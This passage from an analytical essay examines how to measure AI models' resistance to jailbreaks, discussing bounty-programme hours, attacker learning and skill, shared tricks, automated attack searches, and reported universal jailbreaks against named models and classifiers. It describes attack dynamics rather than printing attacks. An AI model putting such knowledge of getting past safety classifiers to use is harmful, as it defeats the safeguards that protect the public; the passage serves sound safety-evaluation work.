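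One likely reason is that attackers learn as they work. Someone who has spent 20 hours on a system knows which disguises the filter catches, so their next hour is more productive than their first. In the bounty programme for the prototype, the average active participant worked for about 26 hours, while the universal jailbreak of the combined classifier took one person 100 hours. If breaking a system takes 100 hours of continuous work by one person, 180 people who each stop after 26 hours could accumulate about 4,700 hours with no chance of success.

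People also differ enormously in skill. If a few attackers can break the system in the time they have and everybody else never will, the sample size is the number of people, not the number of hours. With no success among 183 participants, the 95% upper bound on the share of capable attackers is 1.6%, or about one in 60. This bound applies only to people like the participants, and a government team or a criminal group may contain nobody like them.

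When attackers share findings, their hours of effort are less independent. Hundreds of people may fail for the same reason until someone posts a useful trick, and then several may succeed within a day. A long run of failures therefore provides less information than the same number of hours from attackers who work separately.

The lack of a report also doesn't always mean that no one found a jailbreak, since someone with a working method might keep it secret if 15,000 dollars seems too little. Sharma and colleagues note that participants were paid as soon as an answer reached half the unprotected model's detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger. In the public challenge, Anthropic announced its prizes of 10,000 and 20,000 dollars on the third day, which may help explain the late successes.

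If the rate varies from hour to hour but the hours are independent, the chance of no success depends on the sum of the hourly rates, so the bound holds for the average hour those participants worked. It doesn't hold for the most advanced participant's next hour or for a better attacker's first hour. If the hours aren't independent, even the bound on the average is too optimistic.

Claude Fable 5 may be a recent example. According to Arms Cyber, a security company, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it before its 2026 release without finding a universal jailbreak, but attackers compromised its safeguards within 48 hours of launch. The formula gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of effort, and users worldwide could put in that many hours almost immediately after a release. However, Arms Cyber's account is second-hand, and "compromised" may refer to methods that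 weren't universal.

### Whether expert hours are repeatable

Expert time can serve as the standard for other measures only if a second team would get a similar result. The institute's published comparison reports only one time per system. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the times for two equally strong systems will differ by a factor of two or more in two-thirds of such comparisons, and by a factor of 40 or more in about one in 20. The gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. It is more convincing because the earlier system was broken with a known method and the later one required a new one. A difference between six and seven hours would not be evidence that one system is stronger.

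Breaking time also depends on what the experts already know. A system that took seven hours to break may take 10 minutes once someone publishes the method. Red teamers also bring experience from earlier systems. In May 2025, when Anthropic started a bounty programme to test the classifiers on its new Claude Opus 4 model, it moved participants from the programme that had just ended. If experts improve with each system, an increase in breaking time understates how much the safeguards have improved, and a constant time may hide progress.

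The hours needed also depend on the attackers' access. Participants in the public challenge had an automated judge that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which Anthropic notes a real attacker would lack. They also faced classifiers that stayed the same all week, whereas a company defending a live product could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the filters and fix a weakness during the attack. Both differences make a challenge easier than a real attack, so its hours could underestimate the time novices would need and still overestimate the time experts would need.

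The number of hours also depends on what counts as a successful break. The bounty programme required answers to all ten questions, while the institute looks for a high rate of compliance with accuracy close to that of an unprotected model. Answers that pass such a test can still differ in quality. In tests of two attacks of the kind that worked on the earlier classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one and 32% under the other. An attacker who needs correct answers would have to keep working beyond the recorded hours.

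Even the hours are estimates. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each participant sent a message, and chose the block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported. Their 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that people may overstate their time. A better standard would use logged hours from several independent teams on each system. The industry has not yet agreed on a scale for grading jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, that grades ease of discovery from 0 to 3, but the forum advises against relying on it during the consultation.

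A fixed automated search is easier to repeat than testing by human experts. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. Experts guided a third of the attacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and lists the cost for them as "above $14,200".

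If the unsuccessful search cost 14,200 dollars, the formula for zero successes gives a 95% lower bound of only about 4,700 dollars on the expected cost. The leaderboard's automated judges also missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology. Unless FAR.AI corrected for this, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the three-quarters threshold. A model without universal jailbreaks may also still have many partial ones. Franco's automated attacks got 702 harmful answers from Fable 5, in every category of harm.

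The search is a proxy for expert effort. Its two zero results are a floor effect, so they cannot show any difference between the strongest systems. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a different automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A Russian-language article on the media platform MirTesen reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. If that second-hand account is right, experts broke a system in which 1,500 attacks built from public techniques had found nothing.
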